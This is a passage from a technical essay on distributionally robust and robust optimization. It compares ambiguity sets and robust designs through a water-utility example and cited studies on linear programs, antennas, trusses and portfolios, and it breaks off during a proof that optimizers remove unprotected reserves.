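If the ambiguity set contains only one distribution, a distributionally robust chance constraint is an ordinary chance constraint. If the set contains every distribution on some set of outcomes, the worst distribution puts all its probability on the worst outcome, and the problem becomes robust optimization with that set of outcomes as the uncertainty set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) therefore places the method between robust optimization and stochastic optimization, which assumes a known distribution.

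The case for planning against the worst distribution is partly psychological. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) connect it to Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one whose mix they don't know, even though the second might offer better odds.

The same survey starts by fixing a set of possible outcomes, and the distributions in every ambiguity set give probability only to those outcomes. An event that nobody has observed can therefore affect the plan only if it is one of those outcomes and some distribution in the ambiguity set gives it enough probability. The three main families of ambiguity sets differ on the second condition.

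### Moment sets

Rahimian and Mehrotra trace the method to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor, a seller who has to order stock before learning the demand. Scarf assumed that the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order with the best worst-case expected profit. The utility faces the same kind of decision when it buys capacity. Suppose each unit of capacity costs 1, each unit of unmet demand costs 100, and demand has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected shortage is then

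$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(D - x, 0)\big] = \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}|D - x| - (x - \mu)\big) \le \tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\sigma^2 + (x-\mu)^2} - (x - \mu)\Big).$$

The inequality holds because the average size of a quantity can't exceed the square root of its average square. It becomes an equality when demand takes just two values, one on each side of $x$ and equally far from it. With $\mu = 100$ and $\sigma = 5$, the plan that does best in the worst case is $x = 124.6$, compared with 111.6 if demand is normally distributed. The worst distribution for this plan has demand of 99.5 on 99 percent of days and 149.7 on the rest.

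Real demand is unlikely to look like that. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, call it a "curious assumption" that a planner knows the moments exactly and nothing else about the distribution. They cite work by Wang and colleagues showing that orders based on Scarf's approach do poorly under more likely distributions.

For a reliability requirement, the relevant result is the one-sided Chebyshev bound. If $D \ge \mu + a$ with $a > 0$, then $(D - \mu + t)^2 \ge (a + t)^2$ for any $t \ge 0$, so Markov's inequality gives

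$$P(D \ge \mu + a) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 + t^2}{(a+t)^2} \;=\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + a^2} \quad \text{when } t = \sigma^2/a.$$

Setting the bound to 1 percent gives $a = 5\sqrt{99}$, so the utility needs a capacity of 149.7. This is more than four times the reserve needed under the normal distribution, and all of the increase comes from not knowing the distribution's shape.

This moment set allows demand of any size but limits how probable each size can be. Demand of 140, as in the earlier heat wave, can have a probability of up to 1.5 percent, and demand of 1,000 can have a probability of up to 0.003 percent. A capacity of 149.7 is enough for the heat wave, even if the analyst has no record of any heat wave.

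Suppose the analyst now adds that demand always lies between 80 and 120. The required capacity falls to 120, because no distribution in the set can go higher. It can't fall further at 99 percent reliability, because the mean and variance still allow a demand of exactly 120 with a probability of 5.9 percent. This matches the box requirement, so the mean and variance don't lower the requirement at 99 percent reliability, though at 90 percent they lower it to 115. Adding the range cuts the reserve from 49.7 to 20 at 99 percent reliability and leaves the heat wave uncovered.

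The moments may also be wrong. If the districts' demands have a correlation of 0.3 that the analyst overlooked, the standard deviation is 9.6 instead of 5, and the bound on the chance of shortage at a capacity of 149.7 rises from 1 percent to 3.6 percent. Kuhn and colleagues describe a set by Delage and Ye that allows for such errors by keeping the mean within an ellipsoid around its estimate and capping the variance at a chosen multiple of its estimate. To cover the overlooked correlation, that multiple would have to be at least 3.7. Given enough independent samples, the planner can choose the multiple and the size of the ellipsoid so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence.

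### φ-divergence sets

A planner with records can start from a reference distribution, usually one that gives each recorded day equal weight, and include all distributions close to it. A φ-divergence measures closeness by comparing the two probabilities of each outcome:

$$D_\phi(p, q) = \sum_j q_j\, \phi\!\left(\frac{p_j}{q_j}\right).$$

Here $q_j$ is the reference probability of outcome $j$, $p_j$ is its probability under the alternative distribution, and $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1) = 0$. The ambiguity set contains every $p$ whose divergence from $q$ is at most a chosen radius $r$. The best-known example, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, uses $\phi(s) = s \log s - s + 1$.

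These sets suit the second kind of omission, a wrong probability. In the earlier example, the analyst put the chance of demand above 110 at 1 in 100 when it was really 1 in 10. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between those two beliefs is

$$0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.01} + 0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.99} \approx 0.145,$$

so a radius of 0.145 is enough to include the correct probability.

But if an outcome is missing from the reference distribution, $q_j = 0$ and the ratio $p_j/q_j$ is undefined. By convention, the outcome's contribution to the divergence is then $p_j$ times the limit of $\phi(s)/s$ as $s$ grows. When $\phi$ grows faster than linearly, this limit is infinite, so any distribution that gives the missing outcome positive probability is infinitely far from the reference.

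Suppose the utility has 50 days of records, and the highest demand was 109, on one day. That day has a weight of 2 percent, so a 99 percent requirement already calls for a capacity of 109 without any robustness. A larger Kullback-Leibler radius can raise that day's weight almost to 1, but a capacity of 109 still covers every distribution in the set, so no radius raises the required capacity above 109.

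Conditional value-at-risk ignores zero-probability events for a similar reason. It belongs to a broad class of risk measures that, as Kuhn and colleagues explain, are worst-case expectations over particular sets of distributions. At a level of 1 percent, it is the worst expected loss when each outcome's probability can be multiplied by up to 100, which leaves a probability of zero unchanged.

Not every φ-divergence excludes unrecorded outcomes. The survey by Kuhn and colleagues lists the limit for the common ones:

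| Divergence | $\phi(s)$ | Limit of $\phi(s)/s$ | Can an unrecorded outcome have positive probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | $s\log s - s + 1$ | infinite | no |
| Pearson $\chi^2$ | $(s-1)^2$ | infinite | no |
| Cressie-Read, $\beta > 1$ | $\frac{s^\beta - \beta s + \beta - 1}{\beta(\beta-1)}$ | infinite | no |
| Cressie-Read, $0 < \beta < 1$ | same formula | $1/(1-\beta)$ | yes |
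| Likelihood (Burg entropy) | $-\log s + s - 1$ | 1 | yes |
| Neyman $\chi^2$ | $(s-1)^2/s$ | 1 | yes |
| Total variation | $\frac12 \lvert s-1\rvert$ | 1/2 | yes |

The divergences that do allow it have the opposite weakness. With total variation, a radius of $r$ lets a probability of $r$ move to any outcome in the support. The utility's requirement stays at 109 until $r$ exceeds 1 percent, then jumps to the largest demand the model allows, which is 120 if the range is 80 to 120. If demand has no upper limit, no capacity is enough. Burg entropy lets a probability of up to $1 - e^{-r}$ move in the same way, so the jump comes at almost the same radius. Gao and Kleywegt point out that the amount of probability that can move depends only on the radius, not on how extreme the new outcome is. A demand of 1,000 is therefore as easy to include as a demand of 110.

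Photographs illustrate the underlying problem. A camera loses contrast, so the planner sees only a slightly washed-out version of the true image. A third image is too dark to show much detail. When the images are compared by how often each shade of gray appears, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the washed-out image is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one. Any radius large enough to include the true image therefore also includes the dark one. The divergence treats neighboring shades as unrelated, so it doesn't reflect how slightly the camera changed each pixel's shade.

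### Wasserstein sets

The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart outcomes are. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W(P, Q) = \min_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_\gamma |D - D'|,$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all joint distributions in which $D$ follows $P$ and $D'$ follows $Q$. Computer scientists also call it the earth mover's distance. A Wasserstein set contains every distribution within a radius $r$ of the reference, so probability can move to a value that nobody has recorded, but moving it further uses up more of the radius.

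With the same 50 days and a radius of 0.1, the utility's requirement is 119. The smallest change that creates a 1 percent chance of high demand moves half the weight of the 109 day upward. Moving a probability of 0.01 by 10 units uses $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$, the entire radius. The worst distribution therefore has 51 possible values, the 50 recorded ones and 119. Gao and Kleywegt show more generally that, with $N$ data points, if a worst distribution exists, there is one with at most $N + 1$ values. The set also includes the heat wave's demand of 140, but with a probability of at most 0.1/31, or about 0.3 percent. Covering it at 99 percent reliability would take a radius of 0.31.

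To find the worst expected loss without searching over all distributions, Gao and Kleywegt use duality. For recorded outcomes $\hat\xi_1, \dots, \hat\xi_N$, the worst expected loss equals

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big\{ \lambda r + \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \max_{\xi}\big[\ell(x, \xi) - \lambda |\xi - \hat\xi_i|\big] \Big\}.$$

The variable $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of distance. Each recorded outcome moves to the point where the added loss minus the penalty for moving there is largest.

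Under this formula, robustness may add no spare capacity if the utility minimizes expected cost instead of meeting a reliability requirement. Suppose again that capacity costs 1 per unit, unmet demand costs 100 per unit, and the model places no upper limit on demand. If $\lambda$ is below 100, moving a day's demand upward adds more to the loss than the penalty subtracts, so the inner maximum is infinite. At $\lambda = 100$, no move increases the penalized loss. The worst expected cost is therefore the average cost over the recorded days plus $100r$, whatever the capacity. Since the extra term is the same for every plan, the cheapest capacity is still 109, as it was without robustness. The utility would get a more cautious cost estimate but none of the 10 units of reserve that the same ambiguity set and radius add under a reliability constraint.

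### Tests on rare component failures

A power line either works or fails, and a network with $n$ such components has $2^n$ possible states, most of which no one has observed. *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties* (Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim, 2021) applies Wasserstein sets to this problem. Its first example is a small flow network with three nodes that can fail independently. The planner chooses the capacity of each link in advance and incurs a penalty of 1,000 for each unit of unmet demand. Given the true failure probabilities, the best plan installs 100 units of capacity on every link. A planner who optimized against the recorded failures alone needed at least 1,000 samples to come within 5 percent of the best expected cost. Using a Wasserstein set with a radius of 0.001 gave much better results with the same data, and those results varied less from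 one sample to another.

Planning with total variation did no better than planning for the recorded failures alone, and sometimes did worse. Subramanyam and colleagues explain that the worst-case distribution adds just one state to the recorded ones, the failure of the whole network. No link works in that state, so planning for it gives no reason to add capacity anywhere. The plan still leaves out partial failures, where spare links would help.

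They then tested the method on three standard models of power grids, with 14, 30 and 118 nodes. A planner set generation levels before knowing which lines would fail and incurred a large penalty for any imbalance between supply and demand. Lines failed independently, and about one sample in ten contained a failure. They used 100 training sets at each of several sizes and scored each plan on 1,000 new samples. The Wasserstein plans reduced average cost by roughly 15, 10 and 5 percent on the three grids compared with plans based on the recorded failures alone. They improved on robust plans that allowed for up to a fixed number of line failures by about 5, 1 and 15 percent, even though that number was the one that scored best on the test samples. In a separate network design problem with 20 nodes that could fail, the Wasserstein plans improved on plans based on recorded failures by up to 7 percent.

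The distributionally robust plan's advantage over a plan based on recorded failures was largest with few samples and shrank as the number of samples grew. Its advantage over the robust plans grew with more data, because those plans didn't use the data. Planners could leave out failures that were both rare and minor with little effect on the results.

These results support the claim that a Wasserstein set can protect against combinations of failures missing from the record. But the test failures came from the same process as the training failures, in which components fail independently. Subramanyam and colleagues note that real line failures often cascade. The model also already represented every component that failed in the tests.

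### Why the radius shrinks as records accumulate

A Wasserstein set comes with a finite-sample guarantee, which means that a suitable radius makes the set contain the true distribution with a chosen confidence. Subramanyam and colleagues prove one version for a finite list of outcomes. If there are $m$ possible outcomes, the largest distance between any two is $\Delta$, and the planner has $N$ samples, then the set contains the true distribution with probability at least $1 - \beta$ whenever

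$$r \;\ge\; \Delta \sqrt{\frac{m \log(N+1) + \log(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

Suppose the utility's demand is a whole number from 80 to 120, so that $m = 41$ and $\Delta = 40$. With 50 days of records and 95 percent confidence, the radius must be about 51. This radius is larger than the distance between any two demands, so the set contains every distribution on the range and the requirement is 120, the same as for the box. The utility would need about 59 million days of records to get a radius of 0.1 from the formula.

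Subramanyam and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose. In practice, they set $r = \nu\sqrt{\log(N+1)/N}$ and suggest choosing $\nu$ by testing plans on held-out data. In their grid experiments with few samples, $\nu = 0.1$ gave an upper bound on the actual average cost in every run, and $\nu = 0.01$ did so in more than half. Choosing the radius this way produces a less extreme plan but gives up the proven guarantee.

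Under either formula, the radius shrinks toward zero as $N$ grows, because it allows for sampling error, the difference between a finite record and the distribution it came from, which disappears with enough data. Kuhn and colleagues note that the problem then becomes ordinary stochastic optimization under the true distribution. If the utility chooses $\nu$ so that 50 days give a radius of 0.1, then 5,000 days give about 0.015. If those 5,000 demands match a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 5, the requirement falls from 119 to about 114.5, and it approaches 111.6 as the record grows.

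As with the scenario approach, the guarantee requires independent samples from the distribution that future demand will follow. If a new housing estate raises demand by 4 units every day, the capacity of 114.5 falls short on about 1.8 percent of days, while the capacity of 119, based on a hundredth of the data, falls short on about 0.1 percent. The utility with the longer record kept a smaller reserve because it could estimate the old distribution more accurately, so it had less spare capacity when demand rose.

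The planner could choose a radius that allows for such changes. A shift of 4 units on every day corresponds to a Wasserstein distance of 4. But a radius of 4 also lets 1 percent of the probability move by 400 units, so with the 50-day record the requirement becomes 509. A variant called the ∞-Wasserstein distance limits how far any piece of probability can move, instead of the average distance moved, and the requirement is then only 113. The planner has to know that the change will be a modest shift on every day before choosing this variant.

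### Combining several ambiguity sets

*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) deals with planners who have several imperfect data sources, such as a few local records, a larger data set from elsewhere and some published averages. Each source gets an ambiguity set suited to its likely errors, and the planner considers only distributions that belong to all the sets. If the utility also assumed that demand has a mean of at most 104 and a standard deviation of at most 5, its requirement would fall from 509 to 153.7 or less.

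The intersection is hard to compute with. Şen and colleagues cite a result by Rychener and colleagues that, for one common type of Wasserstein set, even deciding whether the sets share any distribution is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Şen and colleagues instead split the loss into one function per source, such that the functions add up to at least the loss at every outcome. The planner finds the worst expected value of each function over its own set, and the sum of these values is an upper bound on the worst expected loss over the intersection. Restricting how the functions can differ makes the best split easy to find. In an experiment that trained a classifier from noisy averages and histograms, this method fell short of the best achievable performance by roughly half as much as using a single set did.

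The approximation may also return a finite bound and a plan when the sources are inconsistent, meaning that no distribution belongs to all the sets. Şen and colleagues warn that a finite bound is no evidence that the sources agree. A planner would want to know about an inconsistency because it might be the first sign that demand has changed or that one source is measuring something different.

Intersecting sets in this way can't add an event that any one of them excludes, because intersection only removes distributions. If two sources have no recorded outcome in common, their Kullback-Leibler sets share no distribution, whatever their radii. Other recent work changes the reference distribution instead. Şen and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Keehan and colleagues that gives older samples less weight so that the set follows gradual change.

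### Decisions that change the probabilities

The ambiguity sets so far don't depend on the plan, but removing a margin can make failure more likely, as when pumps that run at full capacity every day may break more often. Luo and Mehrotra (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, replace the fixed set $\mathcal{P}$ with a set $\mathcal{P}(x)$ that depends on the plan $x$. Their examples include a seller whose price affects demand and a road network where investment makes links less likely to fail in a disaster.

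Suppose the utility estimates that the chance of a breakdown is at most 1 percent when capacity is 110, and that a breakdown does damage worth 500. With a fixed ambiguity set, the worst-case expected cost is $110 + 5 = 115$ at a capacity of 110 and $100 + 5 = 105$ at 100, so cutting the reserve looks worthwhile. If running without spare pumps raises the limit on the breakdown probability to 5 percent, the worst-case expected cost at a capacity of 100 is $100 + 25 = 125$, and the utility should keep the reserve.

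Luo and Mehrotra work out versions for five types of set, including moment, φ-divergence and Wasserstein sets. Duality still turns the inner maximization into a minimization, but the resulting problem is generally nonconvex and needs slower global optimization methods. The planner also has to know how the plan affects the probabilities, and years of records from running at 110 contain little information about running at 100. For their main results, Luo and Mehrotra assume a finite list of outcomes that doesn't depend on the plan. A plan can therefore reduce an outcome's probability to zero, but it can't introduce a kind of failure missing from the list.

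### A supplier outside the model

All of these sets leave the chemical stock at zero if the model doesn't represent deliveries. The uncertain data then consist of demand alone, and the utility's loss has the form $s + g(x, D)$, where $s$ is the stock and $g$ covers the cost of capacity and shortages. For any ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$,

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\, \mathbb{E}_P\big[s + g(x, D)\big] \;=\; s + \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\, \mathbb{E}_P\big[g(x, D)\big].$$

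The right-hand side is smallest at $s = 0$ for any family of sets and any radius. A decision-dependent set gives the same result unless the analyst lets the stock affect the probabilities of demand, which the analyst has no reason to do.

Suppose the analyst adds a second uncertain quantity, the length of a delivery interruption in days, and requires the stock to last through it with 99 percent reliability. None of the 50 recorded days had an interruption. A Kullback-Leibler set around the record requires no stock. Neither does a moment set that takes its mean and variance from the record, since both are zero. A total variation set with a radius above 1 percent requires enough stock for the longest interruption the model allows. A Wasserstein set with a radius of 0.1 requires 10 days of stock, because it lets 1 percent of the probability move from no interruption to one of 10 days.

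That figure depends on how the analyst compares interruptions with demand. For the same radius, the required stock is 10 days if a one-day interruption counts as one unit of demand in the distance, but only one day if it counts as 10 units. The record has no interruptions to help the analyst choose between these two values.

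## The case that robust methods answer the argument

Supporters of robust methods accept that an optimizer uses up unprotected margins. They reply that the planner should write each margin down as a requirement, and the optimizer will then find the cheapest plan that meets them all. The water utility could require enough capacity for any demand up to 120 and enough chemical for any interruption of up to 20 days. The cheapest plan is then $x = 120$, $s = 20$, which costs 140. That is 10 more than the utility's old budget, so its managers have to either find the money or narrow one of the ranges, in which case they at least know which margin they are giving up.

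In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) compare robust optimization to the design of a railroad bridge. Engineers make the bars 30 to 50 percent thicker than the calculation requires, to allow for inaccurate models and rare conditions. A planner can get the same effect by enlarging the uncertainty set. They argue that this is harder with chance constraints because probabilities add up to one, so giving more weight to a dangerous scenario takes weight from others. They also doubt that a probability distribution makes sense for many one-off problems, where the true data are fixed but unknown and the planner can say only that the data lie within some distance of the recorded values.

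The main evidence for this position is a set of examples in which tiny errors ruin the nominal solution and a robust solution avoids the damage, often with little loss in objective value.

### Small errors in 90 linear programs

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, examined 90 problems from NETLIB, a well-known library of linear programs. Many of the coefficients in these problems are numbers like 8.598819, which usually describe a technology or a forecast that nobody knows to seven digits. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore treated these coefficients as uncertain, except in equality constraints, and treated simple fractions as exact.

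They solved each problem with a commercial solver and then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01 percent. In 13 of the 90 problems, the nominal solution then violated some constraint by more than 50 percent of its right-hand side, the limit the constraint sets on the plan. The violation exceeded 100 percent in 6 of those 13 problems and reached 210,000 percent in the worst case, PILOT4.

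One of PILOT4's constraints shows how such a small error can do so much damage. It requires a total of at least 23.4. In the nominal solution, that total is one large number minus another:

$$104{,}958.3 - 104{,}934.9 = 23.4.$$

The first number is a single variable with a coefficient of exactly 1. The second is the sum of seven terms with uncertain coefficients. If all seven coefficients are wrong by 0.1 percent in the harmful direction, the second number grows by 104.9, and the plan misses the requirement by about 450 percent of its value. Even when Ben-Tal and colleagues drew the errors independently, from a range of 0.1 percent either way, the constraint failed half the time, and 18 percent of the time it failed by more than 150 percent.

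The nominal solution meets the constraint with exact equality, so it has no margin. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski computed robust solutions that restore a margin, using both box and ellipsoidal uncertainty sets, and got similar results from the two. Protection against errors of 0.1 percent, ten times larger than those in the first test, never worsened the objective by more than 1 percent.

Each of the fragile problems therefore had a plan within 1 percent of the optimum that tolerated the errors. The solver didn't return it because tolerance doesn't improve the objective in the nominal model. Optimization had used up the whole margin for error to gain less than 1 percent, and a planner who required that margin could have kept it by giving up about that much.

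The loss in objective value does grow with the size of the error, as Bertsimas and Sim's results for PILOT4 with 2 percent errors show. The NETLIB study also did not vary the coefficients in equality constraints, so it did not test the effect of mistakes in them. There was some reason for this omission, since an equation that holds for one value of a coefficient generally fails for another, and a fixed plan therefore can't satisfy it across a range of values.

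### An antenna built on cancellation

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, give a more dramatic example from engineering. An antenna consists of 40 concentric rings, and the designer chooses a weight $x_j$ for the signal from each ring. The antenna's sensitivity in a direction at angle $\theta$ above the plane of the rings depends on the sum

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{40} x_j D_j(\theta),$$

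where $D_j$ describes ring $j$ alone. The sum has to stay between 0.9 and 1 for directions within 13 degrees of vertical. Between 0 and 70 degrees it should be as close to zero as possible, and the largest absolute value it takes there is the sidelobe level, which the designer minimizes.

The nominal design has a sidelobe level of 0.018. But nobody can build an amplifier with exactly the right weight, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski multiplied each weight by a random factor close to 1 and computed the result 100 times for each size of error. They did the same for two robust designs, both of which assumed errors of at most 0.1 percent.

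| Design | Sidelobe level, no errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Robust, box | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

With errors of 0.1 percent in the weights, the nominal antenna has a sidelobe level of 536, which makes it useless. Errors of that size can change the sum of the rings' contributions by at most 0.1 percent of the total of their absolute values. At some angle that total must therefore be at least 536,000, even though the contributions cancel to within 0.018 when the weights are perfect. As in PILOT4, the optimizer found a solution that depends on large numbers canceling almost exactly.

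Robustness raised the sidelobe level to 3.6 times the nominal level in the ellipsoidal design and about 6 times in the box design. Both levels are still small compared with the 0.9 that the antenna needs in its main direction. The nominal level of 0.018 was never achievable in practice, so it is a poor baseline for judging the robust designs.

The last column of the table is the defenders' best evidence, because it shows protection well beyond the uncertainty set. These designs assumed errors of at most 0.1 percent, and errors 20 times larger hardly affected them. The only failure Ben-Tal and Nemirovski recorded was in the ellipsoidal design, where the main beam missed its limits by at most 0.009.

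The robust constraints make the antenna less sensitive to errors of every size because they rule out designs with huge weights. To keep the main beam between 0.9 and 1 under every error of 0.1 percent, the box design can let those errors move the beam by at most 0.05 in either direction. The magnitudes of the rings' contributions at any angle in the beam can therefore add up to no more than 50. The effect of the errors still grows roughly in proportion to their size, but in the box design it started so small that the growth didn't matter. When the errors grew 20 times, the gap between the best and worst sample grew about 18 times, from 0.0004 to 0.0074.

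These results come from 100 random draws in which the rings' errors were independent, so they don't guarantee performance under errors of 2 percent. But the effect is large, and a related example shows a similar one. When the objective was to minimize the root-mean-square distance from an ideal antenna pattern, the nominal design scored 0.014 with no errors, between 0.17 and 0.89 with errors of 0.1 percent, and between 2.9 and 19.6 with errors of 2 percent. A robust design built for errors of 2 percent scored about 0.025 in all three conditions.

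### Trusses and stray loads

A truss is a frame of thin bars joined at nodes, like the side of a steel bridge. In truss design, an engineer divides a fixed amount of material among possible bars to make the frame as stiff as possible under a given load. To do this, the engineer minimizes compliance, which is proportional to the energy the frame stores when the load deforms it. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1997), in *Robust Truss Topology Design via Semidefinite Programming*, start with a frame of six nodes and one set of forces. The optimal design has five bars and a compliance of 16. One of those bars can swing freely around its end, so even the slightest force that isn't horizontal makes the frame collapse.

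The optimizer leaves out the missing braces because they carry no force under the given load. To restore them, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski replaced the single load with an ellipsoid of loads, which includes the original and stray loads up to a tenth as large in every other direction. The robust frame has three extra bars, which use 3.5 percent of the material. Its compliance under the original load is 0.9 percent higher.

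Their larger example is a bracket on a grid of 81 nodes, fixed to a wall on the left and carrying a weight on the right. Under that weight, the nominal design has a compliance of 1. A stray load of 0.5 percent of the weight, in the wrong place, raises it above 8.4. Compliance grows with the square of the load, so a stray load of 10 percent raises it above 3,360. Under the weight, the robust design has a compliance of 1.0024, which is 0.24 percent higher than the nominal design's. Its compliance stays within about 3 percent of the nominal value for every stray load of up to 10 percent.

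The results for other trusses in the same paper are less favorable. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed small towers with three, four or five nodes at the top, where sideways forces twist the structure. When all the forces act together, robustness raises compliance under the loads that the engineer listed by at most 0.3 percent. When the forces act one at a time, as separate loads, it raises that compliance by 9, 29 and 56 percent respectively. The 29 percent increase may be worthwhile for the four-node tower, because the worst compliance over the whole set of loads falls from 37.7 to 1.29. For the five-node tower, the worst compliance falls only from 1.69 to 1.56. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found it hard to say which designs were better. They suggested a compromise, in which the engineer accepts a worst case about 10 percent above the best achievable one and then optimizes for the listed loads.

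The claim that robustness sacrifices almost no nominal performance therefore holds for only some problems. It seems to hold where a fragile nominal optimum performs only slightly better than a robust solution on the nominal problem, and the margin-consumption argument doesn't show how often that happens.

### A portfolio under a changed model

In the examples so far, the errors affected the data of an otherwise correct model. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, also changed the probabilities. In their example, an investor uses 300 months of past returns to divide money among cash and ten stock and bond indices, seeking a high expected return with a low probability of losing money. They note that portfolio optimizers tend to choose extreme allocations, which are very sensitive to estimation errors.

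They computed exact solutions for the recorded returns and compared them with robust portfolios from three uncertainty sets: an ellipsoid, a budget set, and a set built from averages of recorded months. The exact solutions did best on the recorded data, as they should, but their probability of a loss was at most 2 or 3 percentage points lower than with the ellipsoid or the set of averages. The budget set gave more conservative portfolios. Computing 8 exact portfolios took 5.2 hours, while computing 600 robust ones took less than 10 minutes.

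Bertsimas and colleagues then multiplied every return by a random factor between 0.99 and 1.01 and reevaluated the same portfolios. The exact solutions' probability of a loss rose by up to 5 or 6 percentage points. When the factor ranged from 0.98 to 1.02, at least one robust portfolio beat the exact solution at every level of return. Even changes of 5 percent barely affected the results for the budget set, which Bertsimas and colleagues describe as "quite resistant to perturbations of the model".

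This supports the defenders in one respect, since the budget set's protection didn't depend on having the right distribution. But the results come from one random trial, though Bertsimas and colleagues say it was typical. The other two robust methods suffered substantially from the 2 percent changes, so a method can be called robust and still do badly when the model changes. The change was also modest. It added noise to the returns of the same ten indices, but didn't include a crash that hit them all at once or an investment that the investor suddenly couldn't sell.

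### Larger errors and different errors

All of these tests changed numbers that the model already contained. The antenna's designers had modeled errors in the weights, and the test made those errors larger. The result shows that a planner can underestimate the size of a hazard by a factor of 20 and still be safe, but not what happens when the planner leaves the hazard out of the model.

The small weights that make the antenna resilient might also protect it against some faults that its designers didn't include. If a ring is slightly too wide, for example, the resulting error in $D_j$ is multiplied by the weight $x_j$ before it is added to the total, so small weights should limit the harm. In the terms of the first section, small weights are a shared margin. They can't help if the receiver loses power, because that failure doesn't act through the weights. Protection can also fail to carry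 over between errors that look closely related. Some controllers designed to tolerate errors in the model of a machine fail when their own settings are slightly off.

The bridge has the same sort of shared margin. Thicker bars help against heavy trains, weak steel and calculation errors, so an engineer who plans for a wider range of loads also gets some protection against the other two. Enlarging an uncertainty set has this effect only if the quantities in it affect the part that needs the reserve, which is why widening the range of demand never leads the water utility to buy any chemical.

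### Adding a hazard after someone recognizes it

Defenders of robust methods reply that once the analyst recognizes that deliveries can fail, one more constraint restores the stock in the empty chemical store, as in the plan with $x = 120$ and $s = 20$. No optimizer can then remove that stock. They regard an omitted hazard as a correctable mistake in a particular model, not evidence against the method.

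The truss work is a good example of such a correction. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe the usual way of designing a truss as listing a few loads and relying on the engineer's ability to "guess right". They saw that designs made this way collapsed under loads missing from the list, and they added those loads. They didn't have to guess each one, because their ellipsoid covers every small force at the nodes they chose to protect, whether it comes from wind, a worker's weight or a knock from a crane. Planners of power grids and supply chains also use sets that describe effects and leave out their causes.

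But the ellipsoid covers only the effects of loads in the model, where the frame deforms in proportion to the load. In reality, a slender frame under compression can also buckle, suddenly bowing sideways once the load passes a critical value. No load produces this sudden change in a proportional model, so enlarging the ellipsoid can't account for it. *Optimal Design of Trusses Under a Nonconvex Global Buckling Constraint* (Ben-Tal, Jarre, Kočvara and colleagues, 2000) adds a buckling constraint to the design problem, but the constraint is nonconvex, which makes the problem harder to solve. The braces that protect against stray loads may well help against buckling too, but an engineer who wants to rely on that has to model buckling first.

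Anyone who makes this reply concedes that widening an uncertainty set did not protect against buckling, and that someone who already knew about buckling had to change the equations. Ben-Tal and colleagues acknowledge this limit in *Robust Optimization*, which describes the method as applying to problems whose numerical data can be uncertain but whose structure is known in advance. They also assume that the planner is responsible for the consequences of a decision "when, and only when" the data lie in the uncertainty set. That assumption is reasonable for defining a mathematical problem, but a water utility that has no treatment chemical is still responsible for its water, whatever its analyst assumed.

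The reply also depends on how people come to recognize a hazard. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found the weakness of the nominal truss by applying other loads to the same equations, before anybody built anything. An analyst can search for fragile values this way with little effort. Buckling doesn't show up in such a search, but engineers had understood it for generations. The reply is most convincing in fields like these, where the list of possible failures was established long ago. It is weaker for a very capable optimizer if, as Marklund and colleagues argue, there are too many possible failures to list.

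If neither calculation nor experience reveals a hazard, planners learn of it only when it happens. Suppose the old utility kept 20 days of stock out of habit, and nobody remembered why. It would have come through its first 20-day strike unharmed. The optimized utility saves 20 in every planning period until that strike, which then costs it 20,000, at 1,000 for each day without treatment. It can add the constraint afterwards, so a second strike will do no damage.

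## The case that robust methods move the problem to the uncertainty set

The optimized utility had no chemical on the first day of the strike because its model contained no delivery interruptions. Defenders of robust methods treat this as an analyst's mistake that one more constraint corrects. Critics reply that robust optimization only moves the mistake from leaving a margin out of the objective to leaving a hazard out of the uncertainty set, and that the optimizer removes the margin in either case. This claim has a short proof for a dedicated margin like the chemical stock.

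### Why no uncertainty set restores the chemical stock

Let $s$ be a reserve that can't go below $s_{\min}$, and let $x$ stand for all the planner's other decisions. The cost $c(x, s)$ rises strictly with $s$. The robust constraints must hold for every $z$ in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{Z}$, and none of them contains $s$:

$$\min_{x,\,s}\; c(x, s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(x, z) \le 0 \;\text{ for all } z \in \mathcal{Z} \text{ and all } i, \quad s \ge s_{\min}.$$

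Every optimal plan then has $s = s_{\min}$:

1. Suppose an optimal plan $(x^*, s^*)$ has $s^* > s_{\min}$.
2. Reduce the reserve to $s_{\min}$ and leave $x^*$ unchanged. The robust constraints don't contain $s$, so they still hold for every $z$ in $\mathcal{Z}$.
3. The new plan costs less, so $(x^*, s^*)$ was not optimal.

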